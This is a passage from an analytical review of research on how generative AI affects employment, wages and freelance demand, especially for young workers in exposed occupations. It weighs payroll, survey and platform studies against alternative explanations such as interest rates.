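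Cognitive workers as a group lose less when wages adjust slowly. Their total pay (wages times employment) falls by about 43% if wages adjust immediately, by 31% if half the gap to the market-clearing wage closes each year, and by about 26% if only a tenth does. When tasks are complements, employers still need much of the work at a higher wage. But slow adjustment concentrates the losses on laid-off workers and makes workers in other occupations and owners of capital worse off.

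### When a pay cut cannot save the job

Wang and Wong's model produces much more unemployment and does not rely on slow pay cuts. In the model, AI improves by learning from the people who use it at work. Employers occasionally get a chance to replace a worker with AI, and they use that chance to renegotiate the wage.

A lower wage transfers value from the worker to the employer but does not change what the job is worth to the two of them together. With Wang and Wong's figures for the United States, replacing a worker is eventually worth 1.95 years of the worker's output to the employer, while the surplus from keeping the job is 0.87 years of output. For keeping the worker to be worth as much to the employer as replacement, the wage would have to be so low that the worker would prefer unemployment.

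The economy can end up in three different states:

- AI loses its usefulness faster than it learns, and employment returns to normal.
- AI replaces workers until too few are left to teach it anything more. Output per worker is much higher than before, but fewer people have jobs.
- AI keeps improving without limit. Jobs become so productive that employers prefer to keep their workers, and employment is slightly higher than before.

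For some parameter values, the economy could reach either the second or the third state, depending on what employers expect. If they expect rapid growth, they keep more workers, AI learns faster from those workers, and the economy grows rapidly as expected.

With Wang and Wong's figures for the United States, the economy reaches the second state. Employment falls from 95% of the workforce to 73%, a relative drop of 23%. About half of the fall, 11.5 percentage points, happens in the first five years. Output per worker rises by 366%, and those who still have jobs earn more.

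The long-run employment rate in this state is the rate at which AI loses its capability divided by the rate at which it learns from workers. Wang and Wong assume that AI would lose half its capability every 18 months if it stopped learning, which gives 0.462 / 0.632, or 73%. If losing half took two years, only 55% of the workforce would have jobs. If it took one year, AI would never take off.

The learning rate is even less certain. Wang and Wong base it on a number that engineers use when training AI, commonly 0.001 but ranging from 0.0001 to 0.01. This number controls how much each training step adjusts an AI model, and has no obvious connection with how much AI learns from an hour of someone's work. At 0.0001 AI would disappear, and at 0.01 only about 7% of people would have jobs. The 23% therefore illustrates how their economic model works, but is a poor basis for a forecast. If AI companies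 can improve their products without learning from workers, employment does not have to settle at this ratio.

The model gives a reason to subsidise jobs that AI threatens. Someone who works with AI improves it for other employers too, but their own employer ignores this benefit and so replaces too many people. Wang and Wong calculate that the best subsidy would raise welfare, measured by the present value of income, by 27% at first and 52% after two decades. These gains depend on the same uncertain learning rate.

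### Changing occupation

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) studies how people move between occupations and what they learn there. It uses a survey that followed Americans from early adulthood until 2022, recording their jobs, pay and five kinds of skill: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. People are less productive at tasks that require more skill than they have, but they gain skill by doing them. They learn most from tasks somewhat beyond their skill and little from tasks far beyond it.

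Althoff and Reichardt estimate that changing occupation leaves a person as badly off as losing 29% of a year's pay. This is in addition to any pay cut they take because their skills don't fit the new job. The estimate is based on ordinary job changes, many of them voluntary. Someone who loses a job along with thousands of colleagues might find it harder to switch.

AI can also make it easier to switch occupations by simplifying tasks, but people already in those occupations then face more competition, as Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks did. In Althoff and Reichardt's scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages eventually rise by 28% and the gap between high and low wages narrows, but some occupations lose more than half their workers. Outcomes vary most among older workers, because some have spent decades acquiring skills that AI makes less valuable and have little time left to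 learn new ones.

The 28% wage gain applies only if everyone uses AI. To explain why many people don't, Althoff and Reichardt add to their model the cost of training workers and reorganising their jobs, which they estimate at about a quarter of a worker's output. With this cost included, average wages rise by only 0.3%. They expect the cost to fall as the technology matures, so wages could stagnate for years before most of the gain arrives.

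Althoff and Reichardt's model has no unemployment, because anyone who leaves an occupation immediately starts work in another. Korinek and colleagues' model includes job search, but not the pay cut workers take when their skills don't suit their new job. Losing a job therefore probably costs workers more than either model suggests.

### Can pay cuts reduce spending?

So far we have assumed that employers can sell whatever they produce, an assumption the economist John Maynard Keynes questioned in the 1930s. If one employer cuts pay, it can afford to hire more people, and its sales hold up because its customers mostly work elsewhere. But if every employer cuts pay, those customers have less money to spend.

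Suppose an economy produces $100 billion of goods a month. Workers earn $60 billion and spend all of it. Owners earn $40 billion and spend half, and companies invest $20 billion, so total spending is also $100 billion. Then pay per unit of output falls by 10%, while prices and investment stay the same. At the old level of output, workers would spend $6 billion less and owners only $3 billion more. Companies could not sell everything they made, so they would produce less and lay people off, which would reduce spending further, until output settled at about $87 billion a month.

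If prices fell as much as pay, workers could buy as many goods as before. But people with mortgages would owe the same amount while earning less, so spending could still fall.

The problem remains when pay is rigid. If employers cut hiring instead of pay, as Galbraith observes, workers who lose their jobs lose their whole wage and are likely to cut their spending sharply. Korinek and colleagues say their model leaves out this feedback, in which layoffs reduce demand and cause more layoffs. Unemployment in the extreme scenario could therefore exceed 12%, and their finding of low unemployment with flexible pay is also less certain.

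The standard reply is that governments and central banks can replace the missing spending. In the example, if the central bank lowers interest rates until companies invest $23 billion instead of $20 billion, output returns to $100 billion and people get their jobs back at the lower wage. The government could also borrow $3 billion a month and spend it.

This works only if policymakers act quickly enough and do enough. Central banks cannot lower interest rates far below zero, because people would hold cash instead, and legislatures can take months to agree on spending. An AI boom might make their job easier for a while, because it would require enormous investment in equipment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. The danger would be greater if companies stopped building while displaced workers were still looking for jobs.

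If too little spending is the only problem, central banks and governments can bring jobs back by increasing it. But more spending cannot retrain a software engineer as an electrician, or raise the pay of someone whose work software does for less. When people lack the skills for growing occupations, extra spending mainly raises pay and prices in those occupations until more people have learned the work.

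## Has employment fallen in the occupations most exposed to generative models?

In the American occupations most exposed to AI, total employment has kept growing, but employment of people in their early twenties has fallen. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for both trends, using the payroll records of millions of workers. Economists disagree about how much of the fall AI explains, because interest rates rose and a pandemic hiring boom ended at about the time generative models came into wide use.

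### How economists measure exposure

An occupation's exposure score measures how much of its work AI can do, or how much of it people already use AI to do. Most scores start from an American government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate whether a language model could greatly speed up each task. In the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, a task counts half if the speedup would require additional software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, scores 0.5. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings of this kind and gives construction work a score of 0.07 and computer and mathematical work 0.74.

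Other scores come from logs of how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index counts how many conversations with Anthropic's model Claude concern each task. It also separates conversations in which Claude does the task for the user from those in which it helps the user do it.

The two approaches can rank the same occupation very differently. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, points out that several clerical occupations score high on what AI could do but low on actual use. Software may be able to do a secretary's work long before the secretary's employer buys it. Usage logs cover only the people who use a particular product, so they can over-represent early adopters.

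In August 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics used five measures of AI exposure, three theoretical and two based on usage, to sort occupations into four categories. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) rank occupations only against each other, so an occupation in the top category need not be highly exposed in absolute terms. The Bureau warns that the categories are not forecasts of adoption or job losses. The theoretical measures assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, before agents could do most of the office tasks in *WorkBench Revisited*.

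The categories also do not distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one. They treat tasks as independent, although the value of a worker's remaining tasks depends on which ones the machine takes over. Employment can therefore rise despite high exposure, as it did for the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's study.

### What the payroll records show

ADP handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure and compare employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

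| Workers | Occupations | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ages | All | +6% |
| All ages | Most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | Three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | Two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 35 to 49 | Two most exposed fifths | +10% |

For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. If their employment had grown as fast as that of others their age, there would be 110, so the shortfall is 19%. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap has continued to widen. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which makes it unlikely that demand for what these occupations produce has simply collapsed.

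Employers have reduced the number of young people in exposed occupations mostly by hiring fewer of them rather than by laying them off. Since 2022, fewer people of every age have been leaving or losing their jobs, and the drop has been at least as large among young workers in these occupations. Korinek and colleagues' model, in which employers leave vacancies unfilled before they lay anyone off, would predict this pattern. Many of the people affected never had one of these jobs, so layoff statistics do not count them.

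Employment has adjusted much more than pay. Base salaries have followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, as one would expect if pay changes slowly, though the records exclude bonuses and shares.

The strongest hint that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations by the share of Claude conversations that automate their tasks. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where this share was one standard deviation higher. The difference is smaller for older workers. In occupations where people mainly use Claude as a helper, young workers did no worse than elsewhere, and employment of those over 40 grew slightly faster. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. But the tasks people hand over to Claude may also be ones that employers found easy to cut or outsource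 for other reasons.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down and taught in a classroom, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced staff also have what they learned on the job. Employment of young workers has indeed grown more slowly in occupations that rely on written knowledge. However, this relationship is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for how many graduates an occupation employs, so the slower growth may have as much to do with graduates as with AI.

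### Could something else explain the gap?

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. For example, they employ more graduates, and more of their work can be done at home. The table shows what happens to the gap when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are alike in these respects, using data from firms they can follow from 2018.

| Compared with occupations that have similar | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed fifth minus least exposed fifth |
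| --- | --- |
| (no adjustment) | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Amounts of remote work | −15.2 points |
| Shares of graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. With all three adjustments, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out there being no gap. But it isn't clear whether to adjust for education. If AI replaces what people learn at university, then comparing only occupations with similar numbers of graduates removes part of AI's effect. If graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment is right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

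Whether remote work explains the fall in junior hiring depends on the data. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler find that exposure no longer predicts a fall once they control for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat the analysis with payroll records and find that exposure still predicts the fall and remote work does not.

A stricter test compares the change in employment among young people in exposed jobs with the change among young people in other jobs at the same firm. If a company that has borrowed too much cuts every kind of job by 20%, employment falls by the same proportion among its young programmers and its young electricians, so the test attributes none of the decline to exposure.

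The best-known estimate comes from the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to others after allowing for shocks to firms, while employment of experienced workers was stable.

The newest version uses a better method to match job titles to occupations, and its within-firm estimate is weaker. It is now about 7% for the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% for the next fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues restrict the sample to larger employers, as they did in the first version, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is about 5%, down from 11% in August 2025, and is no longer statistically significant.

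The 16% figure is therefore out of date. The 19% figure doesn't adjust for what happened to each firm, so it isn't an updated version of the 16%. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the latest results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the sensitivity of the within-firm estimates raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

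### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

In *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that AI is the wrong explanation for the fall in job advertisements in exposed occupations. According to Brookings, they find that advertisements did fall more in these occupations, but that the fall started in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and fits the rise in interest rates better. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before the release.

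Frank and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from unemployment insurance data. They estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups were to claim benefits in each month from January 2015 to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim than, for instance, construction workers. This gap began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some later quarters. In the most exposed occupations, the risk of claiming levelled off after ChatGPT appeared instead of rising faster.

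Frank and colleagues then test whether interest rates could explain this. When they ignore interest rates, exposed occupations seem to have suffered badly from the launch of ChatGPT, but the launch explains almost nothing once they allow exposed occupations to react differently to interest rates than other occupations do. Researchers who only compare the years before and after November 2022 can therefore mistake the effect of higher interest rates for the effect of AI.

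However, insurance claims are a poor way to detect the change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. A graduate whom nobody hires usually can't claim benefits, so claims can easily stay low while hiring is weak. The 22 groups also combine all ages, so including experienced workers would hide most of what happens to young ones. The national average may hide local losses too. In a few states, including California and Washington, claims by computer and mathematical workers rose after the launch.

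Frank and colleagues' other evidence is more of a challenge because it concerns people entering work. In more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, the graduating classes of 2021 and later were less likely than earlier classes to start in highly exposed jobs, and this began months before ChatGPT launched. After the launch, graduates whose courses had covered more of what language models can do found work sooner. That would be surprising if such knowledge had lost most of its value, although students who choose these courses may differ from others. The profiles only record jobs that started by December 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

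Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied to the critics in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026). They point out that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. They concede that their measure of sensitivity is coarse and does not distinguish between age groups. It is also based on data from before 2020, so it may not capture how the rate increases of 2022 affected office work.

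They conceded more about the timing. When they compare workers within firms, the decline only becomes noticeable in 2024, and they attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. This weakens the case that ChatGPT's release had an immediate effect. But 2024 is a more plausible date for AI to start affecting hiring, since few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months of its release.

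The August 2026 update finds that employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall returned exposed occupations to their 2018 and 2019 position by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. If employers had only been correcting their pandemic hiring, the decline should have ended in 2022. The gap has also kept growing even though interest rates have come down from their peak.

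Fortune (2026) reports another explanation from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who blames a labour market in which firms neither hire nor fire much. When few people leave their jobs, few openings appear, and those looking for a first job suffer most. But employment among young people in less exposed occupations has risen 10%. A general hiring slowdown might still hit exposed occupations harder because more people enter them straight from university. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in occupations that employ few graduates, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

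In my reading of dates alone, neither side can win.

Frank and colleagues note that AI improved gradually before and after ChatGPT's release, and that employers may act on what they expect AI to do. No single month therefore marks the start of the AI period.

### Employers and workers who adopted AI

A more direct test is to compare how people and firms that use AI have fared with how those that don't have fared. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) do this for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, customer support, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

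Chatbot users earn more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT, so Humlum and Vestergaard compare changes in earnings. If earnings grew by 6% for both users and similar non-users, the estimated effect is zero, even though users earn more.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* finds that chatbots have had roughly zero effect on earnings and hours. Its estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's release. The same is true for daily users, for users who report large time savings, and in each of the 11 occupations studied. According to a summary of the paper, 98% of users say that chatbots have not affected their earnings.

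Work has nevertheless changed. About 17% of users at workplaces that actively support chatbots have taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produces. Most users (85%) spend the time they save on other parts of their job, which helps explain why hours have not fallen. Users are also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Among those who did, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than among other workers, but there are too few of them to affect the average.

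Employment has declined among young Danes in exposed occupations, much as in the United States. But Humlum and Vestergaard find that the decline is no larger at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at others, even where employers also provide training and their own AI tools. If AI had replaced junior staff at the firms using it, the decline should have been larger there. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

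The comparison would miss anything that affects both groups. About 40% of workers at Danish workplaces that do nothing to promote chatbots have used them, so the two groups differ less than one would expect from their employers' policies. A firm that uses AI may also take customers from one that does not, causing the second firm to stop hiring. And employers without AI may leave junior posts empty because they expect to need fewer people soon. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that makes this last possibility less likely. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to believe it could automate more office work, but did not change their hiring plans.

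The Danish records also end in December 2024. They describe chatbots that answer questions, and can't show what happens when agents complete whole tasks.

American evidence on firms that adopt AI is mixed. Frank and colleagues cite analyses of job advertisements that show no reduction in hiring at the firms that use AI most, but Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that fewer people enter junior roles. They identify adopters from advertisements that ask for generative AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures ordinary chatbot use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot see which of ADP's clients use AI, so they compare states. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states where people use it least. But states with many Claude users also tend to have large technology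 industries, which may partly explain the difference.

### Do other American data agree?

The sample of ADP clients overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations and includes very few firms with under ten employees. Young people who would once have joined a large company may now work for a start-up that the data do not cover.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues check their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The table compares the two sources from 2022 to 2024, again for 22- to 25-year-olds.

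| Sector | Gap between most and least exposed fifths, ADP | Same gap, American Community Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The survey's overall gap is small enough to be chance. Part of the difference from ADP's figure comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the 2024 survey to match the population. Without weights, the gap is −4.7 points, still far smaller than ADP's, so it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to all young Americans. But the two independent sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where one would expect AI's effects to appear first. In schools, hospitals and government, the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than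 those in other jobs, which may have offset much of the loss.

Monthly household surveys are less useful here because they include too few young people in each occupation. Brookings reports that Eckhardt and Goldschlag used one such survey and found that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations than in others. Their result covers workers of all ages, so junior hiring could still have fallen.

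Whether total employment in exposed occupations is growing depends on which occupations are counted and the starting year. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports on 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed, which total about 10 million jobs. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2%, or about 20,000 jobs, between May 2024 and May 2025, while total US employment rose by 0.8%. Growth at that average rate would have added about 80,000 jobs. The 18 include medical secretaries, whose number is growing quickly, so combined employment in the other occupations fell by more than 0.2%.

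*Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, finds the opposite over a longer period. Between 2017–2019 and January 2023–June 2026, employment fell by about 3% in occupations with an exposure score of 0 and rose by about 9% in those with a score of 3.5. Nearly all of that growth went to men. The comparison includes the pandemic boom in office work, so it can't show whether exposed occupations have shrunk since ChatGPT was released.

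### Why a stable total proves little

Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, because people left the labour force, which counts only those who have a job or are looking for one. The labour force has shrunk by a million over the past year.

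Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that firms cannot add jobs because nearly everyone who wants one already has one. If he is right, employers should be competing for workers and real wages should be rising. But real wages fell over the year, as hourly pay rose by 3.0% and prices by 3.7%. This fits weak demand for labour better than a shortage of workers, although prices also rose faster than pay between 2021 and 2023, when jobs were plentiful.

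The unemployment rate can miss job losses because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces the official figures, gives 6.9 million unemployed. The labour force also shrank by a million people, and if they were still looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6%. Many of them may have retired or gone back to studying for reasons unrelated to AI, and the rate does not distinguish them from people who gave up looking.

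Total employment is even less sensitive to what happens to young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in young workers' jobs in those occupations lowers total employment by at most about 0.6%. Measured against the growth in less exposed occupations, the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of total employment over three and a half years, which ordinary growth in other jobs easily offsets.

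Total employment would stay stable if the labour market were working well, with firms needing fewer junior programmers and the people who would have taken those jobs finding others. It would also stay stable at an early stage of displacement, when employers have stopped recruiting but still keep their experienced staff. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did only 1.4% of all work in mid-2026, too little to move national totals much in either case. Brookings adds that the mix of occupations has changed no faster since ChatGPT than it did after computers and the internet came into commercial use, and those technologies took years to affect the statistics.

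Telling the two apart requires knowing what happened to the young people whom firms did not hire. In the ADP sample, most but not all of them found work in other occupations. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while that of workers aged 35 to 40 grew by 11%. The records do not track anyone to an employer outside the sample, so the rest could be working for small firms, studying or unemployed.

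## Have pay and freelance rates fallen where AI does the same work?

Pay in American occupations exposed to AI seems to have fallen by a few percent relative to pay in other occupations. It would have to fall much further to match the cost of AI. Freelancers have lost work in writing and some other trades, but there is less evidence about what clients pay for the work that remains.

A fall in demand for labor can reduce either pay or jobs, so researchers need to measure pay as well as employment. When demand shrank in the market with 100 workers, either the wage fell from $25 to $10 or employment fell from 100 to 40, depending on whether pay could adjust. A study that measured only one of the two could miss the effect entirely.

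Average pay can also rise after a pay cut if lower-paid workers leave. Suppose a firm employs five juniors at $20 an hour and five seniors at $40, so the average is $30. It cuts everyone's pay by 5% and does not replace two juniors who leave. The average rises to almost $31. To avoid mistaking this for a raise, researchers can follow the same people over time, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark, or adjust for changes in who holds the jobs.

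### What Apollo's 6.7% means

The most widely reported estimate, from the asset manager Apollo Global Management, makes no such adjustment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) use average real pay in 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measure exposure by the share of an occupation's tasks that people do with Claude, and call the 11 occupations with a share of at least half highly exposed. These employ 5.8 million people, almost half of them in customer service. They conclude that real wage growth in these occupations declined by 6.7% from 2023, with no detectable effect on employment.

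The 6.7% is a gap in the level of pay, not a change in its yearly growth, because the researchers' equation compares average real pay in 2023–2025 with the average in 2015–2022. HR Dive instead reported a 6.7% decline in wage growth, and Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reported growth that was 6.7 percentage points lower. If pay had been growing by 2% a year, HR Dive's description would imply growth of about 1.9%, and Axios' would imply a fall of 4.7%.

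The figure also seems to exaggerate the gap between the 11 occupations and the rest. Edlich and Slok give a separate estimate for blue-collar work, but none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar, so they must have based that estimate on the exposure scores themselves rather than on two groups of occupations. If the main estimate uses the scores too, 6.7% is the gap between an occupation in which people use Claude for every task and one in which they use it for none. The 11 occupations have an average score of 0.63 and the others 0.15, so the gap between them would be about 3%.

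Other results in the same study also suggest a smaller effect. The gap is 1.9% with a cutoff of 0.4 for high exposure and 1.7% with a cutoff of 0.6. The 1.7% gap could be due to chance. Between 2022 and 2024, average real pay fell by 0.9% in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321. In customer service, average real pay rose by 2.6%.

The 24.3% decline that Edlich and Slok report for service workers is even less reliable. Their examples of service workers include childcare workers, who have an exposure score of 0.01. The only service occupation that scores above 0.5 is medical transcription, which employs 0.03% of the workforce.

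The design also does not show that AI caused the gap. It controls only for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affect every occupation equally. If pay in the 11 occupations had lagged by a little over half a percent a year since 2015, the method would produce a gap of about 3% even without any change when ChatGPT appeared. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected their results.

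They suggest that firms are cutting pay instead of jobs, but their estimates cannot establish this either. They estimate that employment fell by 6.4%, almost the same as pay, with a margin of error nearly five times as wide as the one for pay, so employment may well have fallen too.

### Starting pay has fallen more

Better evidence comes from Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, who study American industries that rely on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. They combine official wage statistics with online profiles and job advertisements collected by the data company Revelio. In the Revelio data, they compare occupations within the same firm and year. They also account for how much of the work people can do from home.

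The table compares an occupation near the top of the exposure range (the 90th percentile) with one near the bottom (the 10th).

| Measure of real pay | Change in the more exposed occupation relative to the less exposed one |
| --- | --- |
| Median hourly pay of all workers, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, all positions, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior positions, 2026 | −7.5% |
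| Starting pay, mid-level positions, 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay, senior positions, 2026 | −1.8% (could be chance) |

Pay for new positions has fallen more than median pay, as one would expect if employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay. Azar and colleagues find no detectable change in employment.

They check whether a change in who employers hire explains the fall in starting pay. The fall averages 5.8% since 2023, and adjusting for gender, race, education and experience reduces it only to about 5.5%. However, the fall for all positions is larger than the fall at any level of seniority, so part of it may reflect a change in the mix of positions or in how the calculation weights them. The 7.5% for junior positions is probably a better guide than the 10.8% to how pay for a given job has changed.

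The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. Azar and colleagues weight the official statistics to make more and less exposed occupations comparable, and without these weights the fall in median pay is only about a quarter as large. Revelio also estimates many starting salaries from a job's characteristics, but the pay stated in job advertisements, which is not estimated, has fallen too. Starting pay has also fallen when the researchers allow for everything that happened to an occupation nationally, in a particular city or within a particular firm. These checks make interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom less convincing explanations here than for Apollo's result.

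All of these are relative changes. If pay rises by 5% in less exposed occupations and stays the same in exposed ones, the exposed workers have fallen behind without becoming poorer.

In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) find that exposure to AI is a minor positive predictor of wages. This need not contradict these results, because people in well-paid jobs that require a lot of education are more likely to encounter AI at work. Exposed workers can therefore earn more than others even while their pay is falling relative to others'.

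### How this fits with the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employment of young people in exposed occupations fell while base pay hardly changed. That is almost the opposite conclusion, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because most people on a payroll already had their job the year before, so a fall in starting pay would take time to affect the average. In the payroll records, too, total employment in the most exposed occupations grew.

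Junior hiring has fallen mainly among people in their early twenties, but Azar and colleagues find that starting pay for junior positions has fallen at every age, and perhaps most for people over 40. An employment study limited to laid-off graduates would miss a 45-year-old who changes jobs and has to accept lower pay.

Azar and colleagues also find that people in exposed occupations change employers less often. The share who move directly to another job each year is 2.8 percentage points lower, a drop of more than a quarter, while the share who leave and stay out of work does not change significantly. With fewer alternatives, these workers have lower reservation wages.

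Employers can then lower pay without losing many people. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, a 1% pay cut used to increase departures by about 5.2%, but since ChatGPT it has increased them by about 2.9%. Azar and colleagues use a standard formula to calculate how far below a worker's marginal product an employer could hold the wage. Someone who adds $50 an hour would have earned about $45.60 before ChatGPT and would earn $42.70 now, 6% less for the same output. Azar and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration, but it shows that wages can fall because employers face less competition for workers, even if AI has not made the work less valuable.

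Chatbots had almost no effect on earnings in the Danish records, but those records may be a poor guide to American pay. ProMarket points out that collective agreements cover about 82% of Danish workers but only about 12% of Americans, so Danish employers have less freedom to adjust wages. Research on earlier technology also gives reason to expect an effect in the United States. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) links patents to American workers' records and finds that labour-saving technologies reduced the earnings of the workers exposed to them.

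### Lower pay because more people can do the job

Pay can fall even if employers want as much work as before at any given wage. Suppose AI lets another 40 people do a job that only 100 could do. If demand stays at L = 200 − 4w, where L is the number of workers and w is the hourly wage, the wage falls from $25 to $15 while employment rises from 100 to 140. The original 100 workers each lose $10 an hour, but the change would look like a success in a study that measured only employment.

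Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, model this effect, which resembles what happened to Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks. Their example is a nurse practitioner who, with AI's guidance, can do parts of a diagnosis that used to require a doctor. They had language models rate how much expertise 19,265 tasks require with and without AI, then estimated how many more people would qualify for each of 923 occupations. They also estimated how much time AI would save in each occupation.

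In the model, an occupation's wage rises if productivity gains outweigh the increase in the number of people who qualify. That number grows most in fairly skilled occupations and only a little at the very top, where few people are close to qualifying even with AI's help. Wages at the bottom rise a little because some workers move up, leaving fewer competitors behind. Lower entry barriers therefore reduce wage inequality, but in the main simulation the productivity gains of the most skilled outweigh this effect and overall inequality rises.

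The changes could take years. In a version of their model that includes retraining, Hosseini and Lichtinger find that lower barriers reduce wage inequality between occupations by about 9% in the long run, with roughly 80% of the effect arriving within nine years. These wages are simulated and depend on language models' predictions of what AI will make easier. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite some support from Klein Teeselink and Carey's analysis of real job advertisements in 39 countries. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose where automation increased the expertise a job requires, but not where automation reduced it.

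*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* describes a similar process for technology in general. New technologies first favour skilled workers, who learn them faster. As the technologies age, they become standardised and other workers can use them too, which reduces the extra pay for skill. A steady supply of new technologies can keep that extra pay high, so programmers who learn each new AI tool early may do well as long as the tools keep changing.

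### Work sold by the job

Freelancers agree a new price with each client instead of earning a salary that an employer can keep fixed, so one would expect AI to affect their pay first.

The first studies after ChatGPT's release found large falls in demand. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, a 2025 review, reports that Demirci and colleagues found that posts for automatable writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with posts for more manual work, and that posts for image creation fell by 17%. It also cites Teutloff and colleagues, who found sharp falls in demand for writing and translation, especially for short jobs. By contrast, web developers at first completed more work and earned more after ChatGPT appeared, according to *AI and jobs*, another 2025 review.

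*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, has newer figures. It found that Upwork posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. The table shows how the mix of posts changed over the following year.

| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Change in share |
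| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Scripts and utilities (small programs) | 1.34% | 0.99% | −26% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| Mobile app development | 5.54% | 7.81% | +41% |

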